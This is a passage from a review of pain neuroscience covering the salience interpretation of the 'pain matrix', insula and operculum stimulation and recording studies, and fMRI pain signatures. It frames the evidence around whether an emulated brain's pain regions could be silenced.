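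Novelty is not the whole explanation, because a rare pulse enlarges the wave when it is stronger than the others but not when it is weaker. Legrain and colleagues can account for this because they define a salient stimulus as one that stands out from its surroundings or from recent events, and a strong pulse stands out more. But salience then covers intensity, novelty and contrast, and intense pain usually has all three, so it is hard to separate salience from pain by experiment.

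The strongest evidence that these brain responses can occur without pain comes from people who are probably not feeling anything. Laser pulses that volunteers found clearly painful when awake failed to rouse them from sleep 70 per cent of the time, but their brains still produced smaller versions of the usual waves. In people made unconscious by a high dose of the sedative propofol, painful stimuli no longer activated the anterior cingulate cortex but still activated the insula and secondary somatosensory cortex. So activity in those two areas, at least as scanners measure it, is not sufficient for pain in an unconscious brain, though it might still contribute to pain in a conscious one.

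In *Neural basis of intensity-dependent brain activity in response to mechanical stimulation* (2026), researchers pressed people's skin with forces of 60, 100 and 180 grams. The anterior insula responded significantly to the two lighter forces but not to the heaviest, which was distinctly painful. They suggest that this region responds to uncertainty about whether a stimulus is harmful, which a clearly painful stimulus removes. This is a guess made after seeing the result, and the heaviest force may still have produced a response that did not reach significance.

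### Lasers, shocks, lights and sounds

Mouraux and colleagues tested the salience view directly by comparing pain with other sensations in the same people. They scanned 14 healthy volunteers with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany activity in the brain. Each person received four kinds of stimulus in a random order, 10 to 19 seconds apart:

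- a 5-millisecond laser pulse to the top of the right foot, which felt like a painful pinprick
- a weak electric pulse at the right ankle, which caused a painless tingle
- a bright white disc, which appeared on a screen above the right foot
- a loud tone, which was louder in the right ear.

The stimuli were all on the right so that location would not affect the results. Everyone received each kind 32 times. Every eight minutes or so, the stimuli stopped for about two minutes while the volunteers rated how strongly each kind captured their attention, from "not salient" to "extremely salient". The average ratings were 6.1 for the laser, 5.2 for the tingle, 5.1 for the tone and 5.0 for the disc. These differences were not statistically significant, but with so few people a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

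All four stimuli activated the secondary somatosensory cortex, insula, anterior cingulate cortex, thalamus and part of the parietal cortex. Mouraux and colleagues concluded that this shared activity made up "the largest part" of the response to the laser, though they did not give a percentage. Only the laser and the tingle activated the foot area of the primary somatosensory cortex. A few small patches in the frontal lobes responded to the laser alone, and most of them lay at the edges of areas that responded to all four stimuli. Those at the edges may appear specific to the laser only because responses to the other stimuli fell just short of the statistical threshold there.

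The size of the response correlated with ratings of salience, whatever the stimulus. Differences in salience accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in the secondary somatosensory cortex, 45 per cent in the posterior insula and 50 per cent in the anterior cingulate cortex, leaving at least half of the variation in each region unexplained.

The data also contained some hints of a preference for pain. On average, the laser produced a larger response than the painless stimuli in the insula, the secondary somatosensory cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex. Mouraux and colleagues attribute this difference to salience, because the laser produced the smaller response when people found it less salient than the other stimuli. The response to the disc was also too weak to detect in the raw signal from the posterior insula.

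The researchers also scanned 14 people who heard only sounds, to rule out the possibility that the volunteers' brains might have responded to the lights and sounds because they were expecting pain. Seventy per cent of the sounds were the same tone, 15 per cent were a higher tone that called for a button press, and 15 per cent were unexpected noises such as whistles. The rare sounds activated much of the same network although nobody expected pain. But the insula and the operculum responded more to the rare tones than to the common one only when the rare tone called for a button press. This suggests that those areas respond to whether a sound matters to the person's task as well as to whether it is surprising.

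### People who cannot feel pain

Naomi Eisenberger, a psychologist who studies social pain, wrote in 2015 that "the most likely interpretation of activity in the pain matrix seems to be pain". She argued against the salience view because nobody had fully ruled out that the supposedly painless stimuli caused some pain. Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues tried to answer this objection in *The “pain matrix” in pain-free individuals* (2016) by scanning people who have never felt pain.

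The researchers tested two people with mutations that disable Nav1.7, a sodium channel in nociceptors, and four people of similar ages without such mutations. They pressed a 0.2-millimetre-wide probe tip against the back of each person's right hand 24 times, for one second each time, with about 47 grams of force. Everyone rated the strength of the sensation and the pain from 0 to 10.

The two groups felt the probe about equally strongly, with an average rating of 4.6 for the pain-free people and 4.4 for the others. The others rated the pain at 3.2 on average, while the pain-free people felt none. Yet the probe activated the usual regions in both pain-free people. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in the matrix as a whole or in the thalamus, insula, secondary somatosensory cortex or anterior cingulate cortex separately.

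With two people in one group and four in the other, only a very large difference would have been statistically significant, so the experiment is better evidence that the matrix can respond without pain than that it responds equally with and without pain. The pain researcher Tor Wager told Scientific American that Salomons and colleagues should have increased the stimulus, measured how activity rose with pain in the controls, and checked whether it rose in the same way in the pain-free people. Mouraux, who was not involved, agreed that he would be more cautious if this were the only evidence, but found the case convincing together with the earlier experiments.

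*Defining the Functional Role of NaV1.7 in Human Nociception* reports that three people with such mutations were poor at detecting warmth and cold but normal at detecting light pressure and vibration. The probe therefore probably activated the pain-free people's brains through the thick fibres that carry touch. So the probe experiment shows that a strong touch can activate the matrix without causing pain, but it does not show whether signals from nociceptors activate different neurons in the same places.

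### Different neurons in the same place

The salience experiments may not rule out specialised pain activity in these regions, mainly because fMRI measures many neurons together. The scanner in Mouraux's experiment divided the brain into blocks of about 3 by 3 by 3.5 millimetres, each of which can contain hundreds of thousands of neurons. If a few neurons in a block respond only to painful stimuli and many more respond to touch as well, the block will appear to respond to both.

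Mouraux and colleagues acknowledge that fMRI could miss pain-specific activity. Recordings from single neurons in the primary somatosensory cortex of animals have found a few that respond only to nociceptive stimuli, scattered among a larger number that also respond to touch. The less selective neurons also fire much faster when something painful happens, so they probably produce most of the signal that fMRI detects. Failing to find pain-specific activity with fMRI is therefore weak evidence against its existence. An emulator could read the activity of every neuron in the model and would not have this problem.

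Different stimuli can also activate the same regions in different patterns. Liang, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Spatial Patterns of Brain Activity Preferentially Reflecting Transient Pain and Stimulus Intensity*, looked for such differences in the 14 original volunteers and 51 new ones. The researchers included Mouraux and Iannetti, who were testing the salience view they had helped propose.

The new volunteers received painful laser pulses and painless electric pulses to the foot and rated the intensity of each one. The researchers paired laser pulses with electric pulses that the same person had rated within half a point of them, and discarded any laser pulse without a match. The matched pulses had average ratings of 4.33 for the laser and 4.34 for the electric stimulus. In a separate experiment, pulses matched this way were also about equally salient.

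Eight of the ten regions that Liang and colleagues examined responded more strongly to the painful pulses. The exceptions were the left and right anterior cingulate cortex, which researchers often link with pain. The same analysis of the original group had found no difference between laser and touch in any region, so the original experiment was probably too small to detect one.

They then trained a computer program to tell painful from painless stimulation by the pattern of activity across the whole pain matrix. The program was right 80 per cent of the time when trained on the new group and tested on the old one, and 69 per cent of the time in the reverse direction. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The program could not do this reliably with any single region, and a program trained on activity outside the matrix did not transfer from one group to the other. This supports the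 idea that pain depends on a distributed pattern.

However, the laser was also the only stimulus that heated the skin. The program may have learned to recognise heat, or some other difference between a laser and an electric pulse. Liang and colleagues accept that they cannot say whether the pattern is specific to the experience of pain, and that it might not appear in chronic pain.

Two more recent studies also found brain responses that were linked more strongly to pain than to other sensations but were not specific to it. *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals* (2025) again found that painful and painless stimuli activated roughly the same regions. The size of the response predicted how sensitive a person was to touch, sound and light as well as to pain, but the link was strongest for pain. *Neural variability reliably encodes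 interindividual differences in the perception of pain intensity* (2025) used EEG and matched the stimuli by intensity ratings. Variability in people's brain responses was more closely related to how well they could distinguish levels of pain than levels of other sensations. But the researchers did not collect salience ratings or measure skin conductance, a common sign of arousal, and they note that a painful stimulus may attract more attention than an equally intense painless one.

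### Salience as a part of pain

Experiments that match stimuli for salience assume that one can hold salience constant and leave pain intact, which may be a mistake. A burn is bad partly because one can't ignore it. *Entangled brains and the experience of pains* (2024), a philosophy paper, predicts that pain's intensity and its salience correspond closely, and suggests that the brain's estimate of salience may affect how intense a stimulus feels. If so, the shared brain activity could help produce pain even though it also occurs without pain, just as flour is part of a cake and of many other things.

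Legrain and colleagues argue that the network's activity is not specific to pain, but they say explicitly that it may contribute to the experience. A brain structure can be necessary for pain without being specific to it, as the reticular formation presumably is. None of the salience experiments removed the network, so they cannot show whether pain would survive its loss.

One patient's case suggests that much of the brain network that responds to painful stimuli is not needed to feel pain. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes someone who had lost much of the insula, anterior cingulate cortex and amygdala on both sides and still felt pain, at times excessively.

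### What silencing these regions would do

Silencing the whole pain matrix in an emulation would probably remove much more than pain. Legrain and colleagues compare the network's function to noticing a wasp as it flies towards one's hand, before it stings. They also cite patients with damage to the operculum and insula who recognised painful stimuli as painful but did not pull away from them. These patients also did not react to threatening gestures, and some neglected sights, sounds and touches. An emulated rat with the same regions silenced might fail to notice a cat or food.

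It would also be hard to tell whether the rat was still in pain. Experimenters usually judge an animal's pain by whether it flinches, turns towards an injury or stops what it is doing, and a salience network would help to produce these same reactions. If the silenced rat did not react to a pinch, it might have stopped feeling pain, or it might still feel pain that no longer directed its attention or movements. An emulated person could at least say whether it hurt, unless the silencing had also affected their ability to notice or report pain.

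The emulator could not confirm that pain was gone by checking that the pain matrix was quiet, because silencing the matrix would make it quiet whether or not pain remained. Tim Salomons told Scientific American that the most dangerous use of brain imaging would be to rule out that somebody is in pain. The check could also fail in the other direction. In Salomons's own experiment, the two pain-free people's matrices responded normally to the probe, so an emulator who relied on this measure would have wrongly concluded that their mutations did not prevent pain.

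## The case for a pain region in the posterior insula and parietal operculum

The salience experiments leave the role of the upper rear part of the insula and the adjoining inner surface of the parietal operculum in dispute. This area is a main destination for signals from the spinothalamic tract, and some researchers think it has a special role in pain, much as the primary visual cortex has in sight. Their most striking evidence comes from electrical stimulation of the cortex in conscious patients. The stimulation very rarely caused pain, but when it did, the electrode was usually in or near this area.

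### Penfield's patients

The Montreal neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield could operate on awake patients using only local anaesthetic for the scalp and skull, because the brain itself has no nociceptors. His 1937 article with Edwin Boldrey drew on 126 such operations (Catani, 2017, *A little man of some importance*). Penfield stimulated the exposed cortex with an electrode and used the patients' movements and the sensations they reported to map the body on the surface of the brain. The patients almost never reported pain.

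Later surgeons had the same experience. *Sensory responses from stimulation of the inferior Rolandic and Sylvian regions* (1983) covers 134 operations under local anaesthetic, mostly on cortex near the deep groove where the insula lies. Patients described 274 sensations, only one of which was pain.

The insula and the inner surface of the operculum are folded out of sight, so the surgeons may have been stimulating the wrong place. But Penfield did reach the insula in some operations. According to *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*, he obtained responses from 82 points on it in 36 patients. At 32 points the current affected the gut or mouth, causing effects such as nausea or a strange taste. At 30 it caused movements or feelings such as tingling, numbness and warmth. Pain is not listed among the typical effects in either group.

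### The Lyon stimulation studies

A group of neurologists in Lyon, including Jean Isnard and François Mauguière, later studied the same folds much more thoroughly. Their patients had epilepsy that drugs did not control, and surgeons needed to find where the seizures began before deciding whether to remove the tissue. They used a coordinate frame to guide thin electrodes through small holes in the skull deep into the brain. Each electrode had a row of contacts along its length, so the neurologists could record from several depths, or pass current through the contacts and ask patients what they felt.

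Ostrowsky, Magnin and colleagues (2002) describe 43 of these patients in *Representation of Pain and Somatic Sensation in the Human Insula*. Stimulating the upper posterior part of the insula caused pain. *"First pain" in humans* describes a series in which stimulation caused pain at 17 of 93 sites in the insula, or 18 per cent. The patients called the pain burning, stinging or disabling and felt it in a definite part of the body. Sites towards the back of the insula were more likely to produce pain, while those towards the front tended to produce sensations in the internal organs.

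Laure Mazzola and her colleagues published the largest series in 2012, covering 4,160 stimulations across many parts of the cortex in 164 consecutive patients. Sixty of the stimulations, or 1.4 per cent, caused pain, and all 60 were in the posterior insula and the adjoining part of the operculum. Stimulating the primary somatosensory cortex, the outer part of the secondary somatosensory cortex, or the anterior and middle cingulate cortex caused no pain, although all these areas regularly respond to painful stimuli in brain scans. Even in the area that did produce pain, only about 10 per cent of the responses were painful.

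### What a low hit rate shows

These numbers weaken the case for a pain region less than they may seem to. If the 60 painful responses were a tenth of all responses from this area, the area gave about 600 responses, or roughly a seventh of all the stimulations if each response counts as one stimulation. If every part of the cortex had been equally likely to produce pain, only about nine of the 60 painful responses would have come from here. So the area is clearly unusual, even though stimulating it usually causes no pain.

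The mixture of neurons in the area may explain why the rate is low. In recordings from monkeys, a small number of neurons in the posterior insula responded to painful stimuli, and many more responded to light touch. An electrode excites whatever cells and fibres are near it, in a pattern that a burn would not produce. If the neurons that matter for pain are few and scattered, most currents will either miss them or excite them along with many others. In the visual cortex, by contrast, nearly all the neurons are involved in sight, and a crude current will often make someone see a flash.

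How much to conclude from the absence of pain elsewhere depends on how often the researchers tried. Suppose each stimulation of a region has a probability p of causing pain, independently of the others. The probability that n stimulations all fail to cause it is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p were 10 per cent, 20 stimulations would all fail about 12 per cent of the time, so 20 failures would be weak evidence that p is lower. With 100 stimulations, all would fail only about once in 38,000 such series. Setting the expression to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, so after 100 failures one can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 3 per cent. Stimulations in the same patient are not fully independent, so the true limit is higher. But even a rate of zero would not show that a region has no part in pain. Stimulating much of the frontal cortex produces nothing the patient notices, although injuries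 there can change a person profoundly.

The positive results are also open to doubt. Liberati, Klöcker and colleagues (2016) point out in *Nociceptive Local Field Potentials Recorded from the Human Insula Are Not Specific* that Ostrowsky's patients were just as likely to feel painless tingling or warmth as pain, and that vivid pain seems to occur mainly when the current enters seizure-prone tissue. In such tissue the current might set off an abnormal discharge that spreads, making it hard to tell which part of the brain caused the pain. Seizures that begin in the insula can also be painful, but this is uncommon.

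There is also some disagreement about the location. *Middle short gyrus of the insula implicated in pain processing*, which studied a separate series of 25 patients, identified a ridge in the front half of the insula. Mazzola and her colleagues describe the current as triggering a network of cortical areas, which then produces the pain. On their account, stimulating the posterior insula may start the process, with much of it happening elsewhere.

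### Following a pain for two hours

Researchers at Oxford instead looked for brain areas whose activity follows an ordinary pain as it grows and fades. They used capsaicin, the compound that makes chillies hot, to cause lasting pain in 17 volunteers, and varied the pain's strength over nearly two hours. The volunteers rated the pain every two and a half minutes while a scanner measured blood flow by arterial spin labelling, which magnetically tags the water in blood on its way to the brain. Unlike most fMRI, this method can measure slow changes over many minutes.

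Many regions had different blood flow at the peak of the pain than at rest. But blood flow rose and fell with the pain ratings only in the dorsal (upper) posterior insula on the side of the brain opposite the pain, even when the researchers used a much less strict statistical threshold. They concluded that the area has a "fundamental role" in human pain.

Davis, Bushnell, Iannetti and colleagues (2015) disputed this conclusion in *Evidence against pain specificity in the dorsal posterior insula*. They mainly objected to the control experiment, in which other volunteers felt a painless vibration. The vibration barely activated the brain, although in earlier studies it had strongly activated the somatosensory cortices and the posterior insula. This suggested that the control was too short and too small to detect much. The Oxford group also had not directly compared pain with vibration, and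 finding a significant effect in one experiment but not in another does not show that the two effects differ.

Davis and colleagues also doubted the location. In one standard atlas, the point where the effect was strongest has a 63 per cent probability of being in the parietal operculum and a 31 per cent probability of being in the insula. They worried that belief in a single pain spot would encourage neurosurgeons to destroy it, although surgeons have had little success in treating pain this way.

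Segerdahl, Mezue and colleagues (2015), the Oxford researchers, replied in *The dorsal posterior insula is not an island in pain*. They said that 12 people had taken part in the control experiment, not seven as Davis and colleagues had written. They also made the missing comparison between pain and vibration, using 12 people from each experiment, 14 minutes of data and sensations with an average intensity of 3 out of 10. Activity in the dorsal posterior insula followed the intensity of pain more closely than that of vibration. They preferred a different atlas, which placed this activity in the insula.

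The two sides turned out to agree on a good deal. Segerdahl and colleagues wrote that "the hunt for a single pain region is redundant" and that they had never claimed to have found one. They still thought that the dorsal posterior insula, possibly along with other areas, might respond only to nociceptive signals that cause pain.

The new comparison answers one of the main objections, but vibration differs from capsaicin in many ways besides being painless, such as not burning. The researchers considered using gentle warmth as the control, but people soon stop noticing it. The researchers also accept that the area might respond to temperature.

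A more basic problem is that they changed the pain by changing the nociceptive input, so the two rose and fell together. The insula's activity may have tracked the input rather than the pain, as activity in its posterior part did in the experiment by Geuter and colleagues. In the predictive formula, it may be closer to S, what the body's signals indicate, than to P, the pain the person feels.

### Heat against sound

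*The parietal operculum preferentially encodes heat pain and not salience* (Horing, Sprenger and Büchel, 2019) reports a much stricter test. Participants received eight-second periods of heat on the forearm, alternating with equally long tones through headphones. Both came in six strengths. Three of the temperatures were below the person's pain threshold and three above it, and three of the tones were loud enough to be unpleasant.

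A salience rating of 6 for heat may not mean the same as a 6 for sound, so Horing and colleagues matched the heat and sound by how much they made people sweat, a sign of arousal. They had to exclude many volunteers whose sweating did not increase with the strength of the stimulus, or who reacted more to the heat than to the sound, and analysed the remaining 26.

In the study, an area counted as preferring pain only if it met four conditions. It had to respond more strongly to painful heat than to painless heat, and more strongly to painful heat than to unpleasant sound. Its response also had to rise more steeply with people's ratings for painful heat than for painless heat, and more steeply for painful heat than for unpleasant sound. Within the region the study focused on, around the insula, one patch towards the back of the parietal operculum met all four conditions. About a centimetre further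 forward, the response to heat rose at much the same rate whether or not the heat hurt. The posterior insula responded more to heat than to sound but did not meet all four conditions.

This is good evidence that salience does not fully explain the response. If it did, equally arousing sounds should have produced a similar response in this patch, and they did not. Horing and colleagues found no overlap between the responses to heat and sound, whereas Mouraux and colleagues had found a great deal. Horing and colleagues suggest that the difference is due to timing. A laser pulse lasting a few thousandths of a second is abrupt and surprising, so much of the response to it may be the brain orienting towards something new. Eight seconds of heat leaves more time for other activity to show.

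The result has limits, which the researchers mostly acknowledge. The heat was at most moderately painful, and one type of control stimulus cannot establish that an area is specific to pain. Nociception might also explain the result. The average pain threshold was 43.3 °C, almost exactly the temperature at which TRPV1 channels begin to open. A patch that received signals from nociceptors with these channels might respond more steeply above that temperature, whether or not it helped to produce the feeling of pain.

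Other experiments point to the operculum. *Comparing neural responses to cutaneous heat and pressure pain in healthy participants* (2025) found that it was active during both heat pain and pressure pain, so its response does not depend on heat. In *Brain regions preferentially responding to transient and iso-intense painful or tactile stimuli* (2019), it responded more to pain than to touch that people had rated as equally intense, but every area that responded more to pain also responded to touch. *The Human Operculo-Insular Cortex Is Pain-Preferentially but Not Pain-Exclusively Activated* (2012) found a similar pattern when it compared painful stimulation of the trigeminal nerve, which serves the face, with smells.

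### Recordings from inside the insula

Electrodes inside the brain might separate pain from salience if fMRI is too blurred to do so. Liberati and colleagues recorded from six people with epilepsy who had electrodes in the insula, with 22 contacts in its posterior part and 25 in its anterior part. The patients received painful laser pulses on the hand, vibrations at a fingertip, loud tones and flashes of light, and rated all four as about equally intense.

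Every participant's insula produced a large wave with two peaks in response to each kind of stimulus. The first peak came 184 milliseconds after a laser pulse on average, compared with 113 after a vibration, which fits the slower nerve fibres that carry nociceptive signals. The waves were otherwise very similar, and they reversed direction at the same electrode contacts, which indicates that they came from the same places. The researchers then used a statistical method to divide the waves into components. Those common to all four stimuli accounted for 88 per cent of the first peak after the laser pulse and 95 per cent of the second. A few components appeared only with the laser and the vibration, and none appeared with the laser alone.

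This makes it very hard to treat the wave as a sign of pain, but it does not rule out a pain region. Liberati and colleagues spaced the stimuli five to ten seconds apart to make them as salient as possible, and a large response to salience could easily hide a small one to pain. *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain*, a 2018 review, gives this as one of two possible reasons why brain responses to pain and other stimuli overlap, the other being that the measurements are too coarse.

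There were also no contacts in the upper part of the anterior long gyrus, one of the two ridges that make up the posterior insula. This spot is close to the area that interested the Oxford group. Liberati and colleagues argue that the gap does not matter, because earlier recordings from the spot showed the same kind of wave after laser pulses. But those recordings show only how it responds to pain. To know whether it is specific to pain, we would need to know how it responds to a tone or a flash.

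According to *The Role of the Insular Cortex in Pain* (2023), painful heat strengthens gamma oscillations (rhythms faster than about 30 cycles per second) in the insula, while harmless stimuli do not. This suggests that the slower waves Liberati measured did not reflect all the activity related to pain. The finding does not settle whether the oscillations help to produce pain or merely accompany the arrival of nociceptive signals.

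### Causing pain and being necessary for it

Researchers can also change the insula's activity without surgery, using magnetic pulses or focused ultrasound. If this reliably reduced pain, it would be better evidence about Sandberg's proposal than any recording, because it would show that the area's activity affects pain. The results would still be hard to interpret. Magnetic fields weaken with distance from the coil, so pulses strong enough to reach the insula also affect the cortex above it. Sham treatment can also relieve pain, as Grahl's did. Even a reduction caused by changing the insula's activity would show only that the area contributes to pain.

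The stimulation studies also don't show that the posterior insula is necessary for pain. Even if stimulating it caused pain every time, a burn might still hurt by another route when the area was inactive. Davis and colleagues cite several patients who still felt pain after damage to the insula. A map of the places where stimulation causes pain is therefore a poor guide to what an emulator should delete.

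If the area mainly relays the strength of signals from the body, silencing it would be much like blocking those signals at a later stage, and phantom pain might continue.

Electrical stimulation outside the cortex can also cause pain. When surgeons stimulated the thalamus of the woman with angina, her chest pain returned. But the thalamus sends signals to the posterior insula and operculum, so her pain may have depended on them. An emulator could test this by silencing both areas on both sides of a copy of her brain, stimulating the thalamus again, and asking the copy whether it hurt. If it did, those areas were not necessary for that pain, and the emulator would have caused the suffering that silencing them was meant to prevent.

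## Multivariate signatures: reading pain from distributed activity

Researchers who stimulate the insula are looking for a place where activity is enough to cause pain, while others look for patterns of activity across many regions. The anterior cingulate cortex may respond to a burn, an upsetting photograph and difficult arithmetic. But strong activity there, combined with strong activity in the thalamus and weak activity behind the forehead, might occur only when something hurts. A multivariate pain signature is a formula that uses such a pattern to predict how much pain someone is in.

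An accurate signature could detect pain in an emulated animal that cannot describe its feelings, and a program that corrected painful patterns of activity would need one. Duff, Moultrie and colleagues (2020) addressed a similar problem in *Inferring pain experience in infants using quantitative whole-brain functional MRI signatures* by applying signatures from adults to the brains of newborn babies.

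### How researchers build a signature

Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, describe how they built the best-known signature. They first scanned 20 healthy volunteers with fMRI while heating each person's left forearm 48 times, 12 times at each of four temperatures. They chose the temperatures for each person so that one felt merely warm and the person rated the others 3, 5 and 7 on a nine-point scale. Each trial started with a warning and an eight-second wait, followed by ten seconds of heat. The volunteer then had a few seconds to recall and rate the pain. Averaging each person's scans at each temperature gave four brain images per person, or 80 in all, each with a pain rating.

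An image consists of thousands of small blocks called voxels, each with a number for its activity. The researchers wanted a weight for every voxel, so that the weighted sum of all the activity would come as close as possible to the rating:

P = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

Here P is the predicted pain, x₁ to xₙ are the activity in each of the n voxels, w₁ to wₙ are their weights, and b is a constant.

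Ordinary regression cannot find these weights because, with thousands of unknowns and only 80 ratings, infinitely many sets of weights would fit the ratings perfectly, most of them by fitting noise. Wager and colleagues first limited the search to areas linked to pain in a database of published imaging studies. They then used LASSO-PCR, which groups voxels whose activity tends to rise and fall together, discards the groups that do little to predict the ratings, and converts what remains back into one weight per voxel.

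The last step is to test the formula on someone new, because a formula nearly always predicts the data used to fit it better than new data. The researchers fitted the weights to 19 volunteers, predicted the ratings of the twentieth, and repeated this until each volunteer had been left out once. The predictions were off by just under one point on average and had a correlation of 0.74 with the real ratings.

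A toy example with three voxels shows why a pattern can succeed where single regions fail. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and −0.4, and the constant is 1. A burn produces activity of 6, 5 and 2, so the predicted pain is

0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 5 − 0.4 × 2 + 1 = 4.7.

A loud noise produces activity of 6, 5 and 6 in the three voxels, and the prediction is 3 + 1.5 − 2.4 + 1 = 3.1. The first two voxels respond identically to both stimuli, so their activity can't distinguish the burn from the noise. The third responds more to the noise, and its negative weight lowers the prediction.

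### The Neurologic Pain Signature

Wager and colleagues called the result the Neurologic Pain Signature. Activity in the thalamus, the hypothalamus, the secondary somatosensory cortex, the anterior cingulate cortex and the front and back of the insula raises the score. To decide whether someone is in pain, researchers compare the score with a threshold. *Sensitivity* is the percentage of painful conditions that score above the threshold, and *specificity* is the percentage of painless conditions that score below it. In an easier test, called a forced choice, researchers compare two images from the same person and pick the one with the higher score as the more painful.

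The researchers tested the signature in three further groups, which brought the total to 114 people. The 33 people in the second group felt heat at six temperatures in a different scanner. The 40 people in the third had recently gone through a romantic breakup and still felt intensely rejected. They felt heat and also looked at photographs of their former partner and of a close friend.

| Painful heat compared with | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct in a forced choice |
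|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth (first group) | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Waiting for the heat (first group) | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Recalling the heat (first group) | 95% | 94% | 100% |
| Warmth (second group) | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Warmth (third group) | 85% | 78% | 93% |
| Photograph of the former partner (third group) | 85% | 73% | 95% |

The figures for the first two groups are inflated because the researchers chose the threshold that gave the fewest errors in each group. In the third group they kept the threshold from the first, as anyone using the signature as a detector would have to use a threshold set in advance. Specificity then fell to between 73 and 78 per cent. About 27 per cent of participants scored above the threshold for pain while looking at their former partner, and 12 per cent did so while looking at their friend.

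Even so, the signature clearly measures something other than distress. The former partner's photograph increased negative feeling relative to the friend's about as much as painful heat did relative to warmth, and it activated many of the regions that respond to pain. Yet the signature did no better than chance in a forced choice between the two photographs. The pattern of weights within a single region, such as the anterior cingulate cortex, could also distinguish the heat from the former partner's photograph, though less accurately than the whole signature.

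It is harder to settle whether the signature measures more than the strength of a sensation. In the second group, it correlated more strongly with reported pain (0.73) than with temperature (0.65), and it still predicted pain after the researchers controlled for temperature. This suggests that it follows the experience more closely than the heat. But it also distinguished intense, painless warmth from mild warmth, so a high score can come from a strong sensation that does not hurt.

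The fourth group, of 21 people, received remifentanil, a powerful opioid painkiller, in doses too low to sedate them. They received it twice, once knowing about it and once after the researchers told them they would get no drug. The signature's response fell as the drug built up in the brain, and was down 53 per cent when the drug level peaked. Knowing about the drug made no detectable difference.

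The neuroscientist Vania Apkarian, in the commentary *A brain signature for acute pain* (2013), considered this a strong demonstration that a pain signature exists. Wager and colleagues were more cautious about its uses. They had tested only heat on one forearm in healthy people, and warned that a low score could not rule out pain that works differently in the brain.

### One region, a network or the whole brain

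A signature that covers many regions may not need all of them. The posterior insula might contain all the useful information about a person's pain, and the other regions might only repeat it. *A multistudy analysis reveals that evoked pain intensity representation is distributed* (Petre, Kragel and colleagues, 2022) tested this by limiting how much of the brain a formula could use. The study combined scans and ratings from 376 people in 11 studies of painful heat, and set aside four of those studies for a final check.

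They divided the brain into 486 regions and fitted one set of formulas that each used a single region. Another set used single networks, which are groups of regions whose activity rises and falls together at rest. Two more formulas each used about 30 per cent of the brain. One covered the known targets of nociceptive signals, and the other covered areas selected from the same kind of database that Wager and colleagues had used. The last formula could use the whole brain.

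Fifty-one of the 486 regions each predicted pain on their own. These included parts of the insula, cingulate cortex, thalamus, brainstem, cerebellum and the areas that control movement. No region was much better than the others, and the best one varied with the people in the sample. When Petre and colleagues used all seven main studies, the best region was a patch of the right anterior cingulate cortex. A region in the parietal operculum, close to the area that interested the Oxford group, was also among the strongest.

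The formulas that used activity from several brain systems predicted pain about 20 per cent more accurately than the best single region or network. The whole-brain formula did no better than the two that used 30 per cent of the brain, so the remaining 70 per cent seems to have added no new information about pain.

The larger formulas have a fairly small advantage. The best single region explained 81 per cent as much of the variation in pain as the whole brain did, which Petre and colleagues call a surprisingly good approximation. When they applied the formulas to the four studies they had kept aside, the whole-brain formula no longer did better than the best region, although it did again once they fitted new formulas to those studies. A region can also carry information about pain without helping to produce it.

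Petre and colleagues also tested their formulas on 18 sets of scans that included pain from pressure on the skin and from stretching the rectum. The painless tasks, which were harder to tell from pain than warmth is, included looking at disturbing pictures, listening to unpleasant sounds, thinking about a romantic rejection, watching others in pain, and holding things in memory. The whole-brain formula had a sensitivity of 76 per cent and a specificity of 77 per cent. The best single region reached 72 per cent on both measures, and the formula based on the database scored highest, with 79 per cent on both. In a separate test, the formula based on nociceptive pathways predicted how unpleasant people found a sound, though the formulas generally predicted pain better.

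The comparison tasks provide some evidence against the salience objection. Some of them capture attention and some are distressing, so a formula that only detected salient events should have done worse. But the formula still scored nearly a quarter of the painless cases as pain, and no finite list of painless tasks can show that it would reject all others.

### Pain beyond the stimulus

Petre and colleagues found that expectations changed people's pain partly through activity that the whole-brain formula detected. The formula did not detect the effects of social cues or of feeling in control of the heat, although both changed how much pain people reported. Other researchers had already built a second signature for influences of this kind, the Stimulus Intensity Independent Pain Signature. It predicts the variation in pain ratings that stimulus strength and the Neurologic Pain Signature do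 not explain.

Botvinik-Nezer, Petre and colleagues (2024), in *Placebo treatment affects brain systems related to affective and cognitive processes*, compared the two signatures in 392 people. The researchers put the same cream on two patches of skin, but described it as an effective painkiller called Prodicaine on one patch and as an inactive cream on the other. During training, they secretly lowered the heat on the Prodicaine patch, as Grahl and colleagues had done. In the scanner, both patches received the same heat and pressure.

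The volunteers rated the heat almost 30 per cent less painful on the Prodicaine patch. They also rated pressure less painful there, though the cream had never appeared to relieve pressure pain before. The Neurologic Pain Signature rose with the temperature, but the placebo made no difference to it. A statistical comparison favoured no effect over some effect by 23 to 1 for heat and 28 to 1 for pressure. The placebo did reduce the second signature. An earlier analysis of 603 people from 20 studies had found that placebos reduced the Neurologic Pain Signature slightly, by 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.66 for pain ratings.

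The placebo may have changed only what people reported, in which case the Neurologic Pain Signature should have stayed the same, as it did. The second signature makes this less likely because it fell along with reported pain, but it was trained on ratings and might reflect how people arrive at them. If the relief was real, the Neurologic Pain Signature did not detect a large change in pain. It would then be closer to a measure of the nociceptive signals reaching the brain than of what a person feels.

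The second explanation fits the remifentanil experiment, in which knowing about the drug made no difference to the signature's response. However, *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation* argues that the signature measures more than input, because it followed people's pain more closely than it followed the stimulus and responded more strongly when the same stimulus hurt more. Both findings could be true if the signature reflects moment-to-moment variation in how strongly a nervous system responds to heat, while expectation acts mostly elsewhere. An emulator who relied on this signature could then get a low score in a person whose expectations were still causing pain. The problem would be especially bad for phantom pain, where there may be no stimulus at all.

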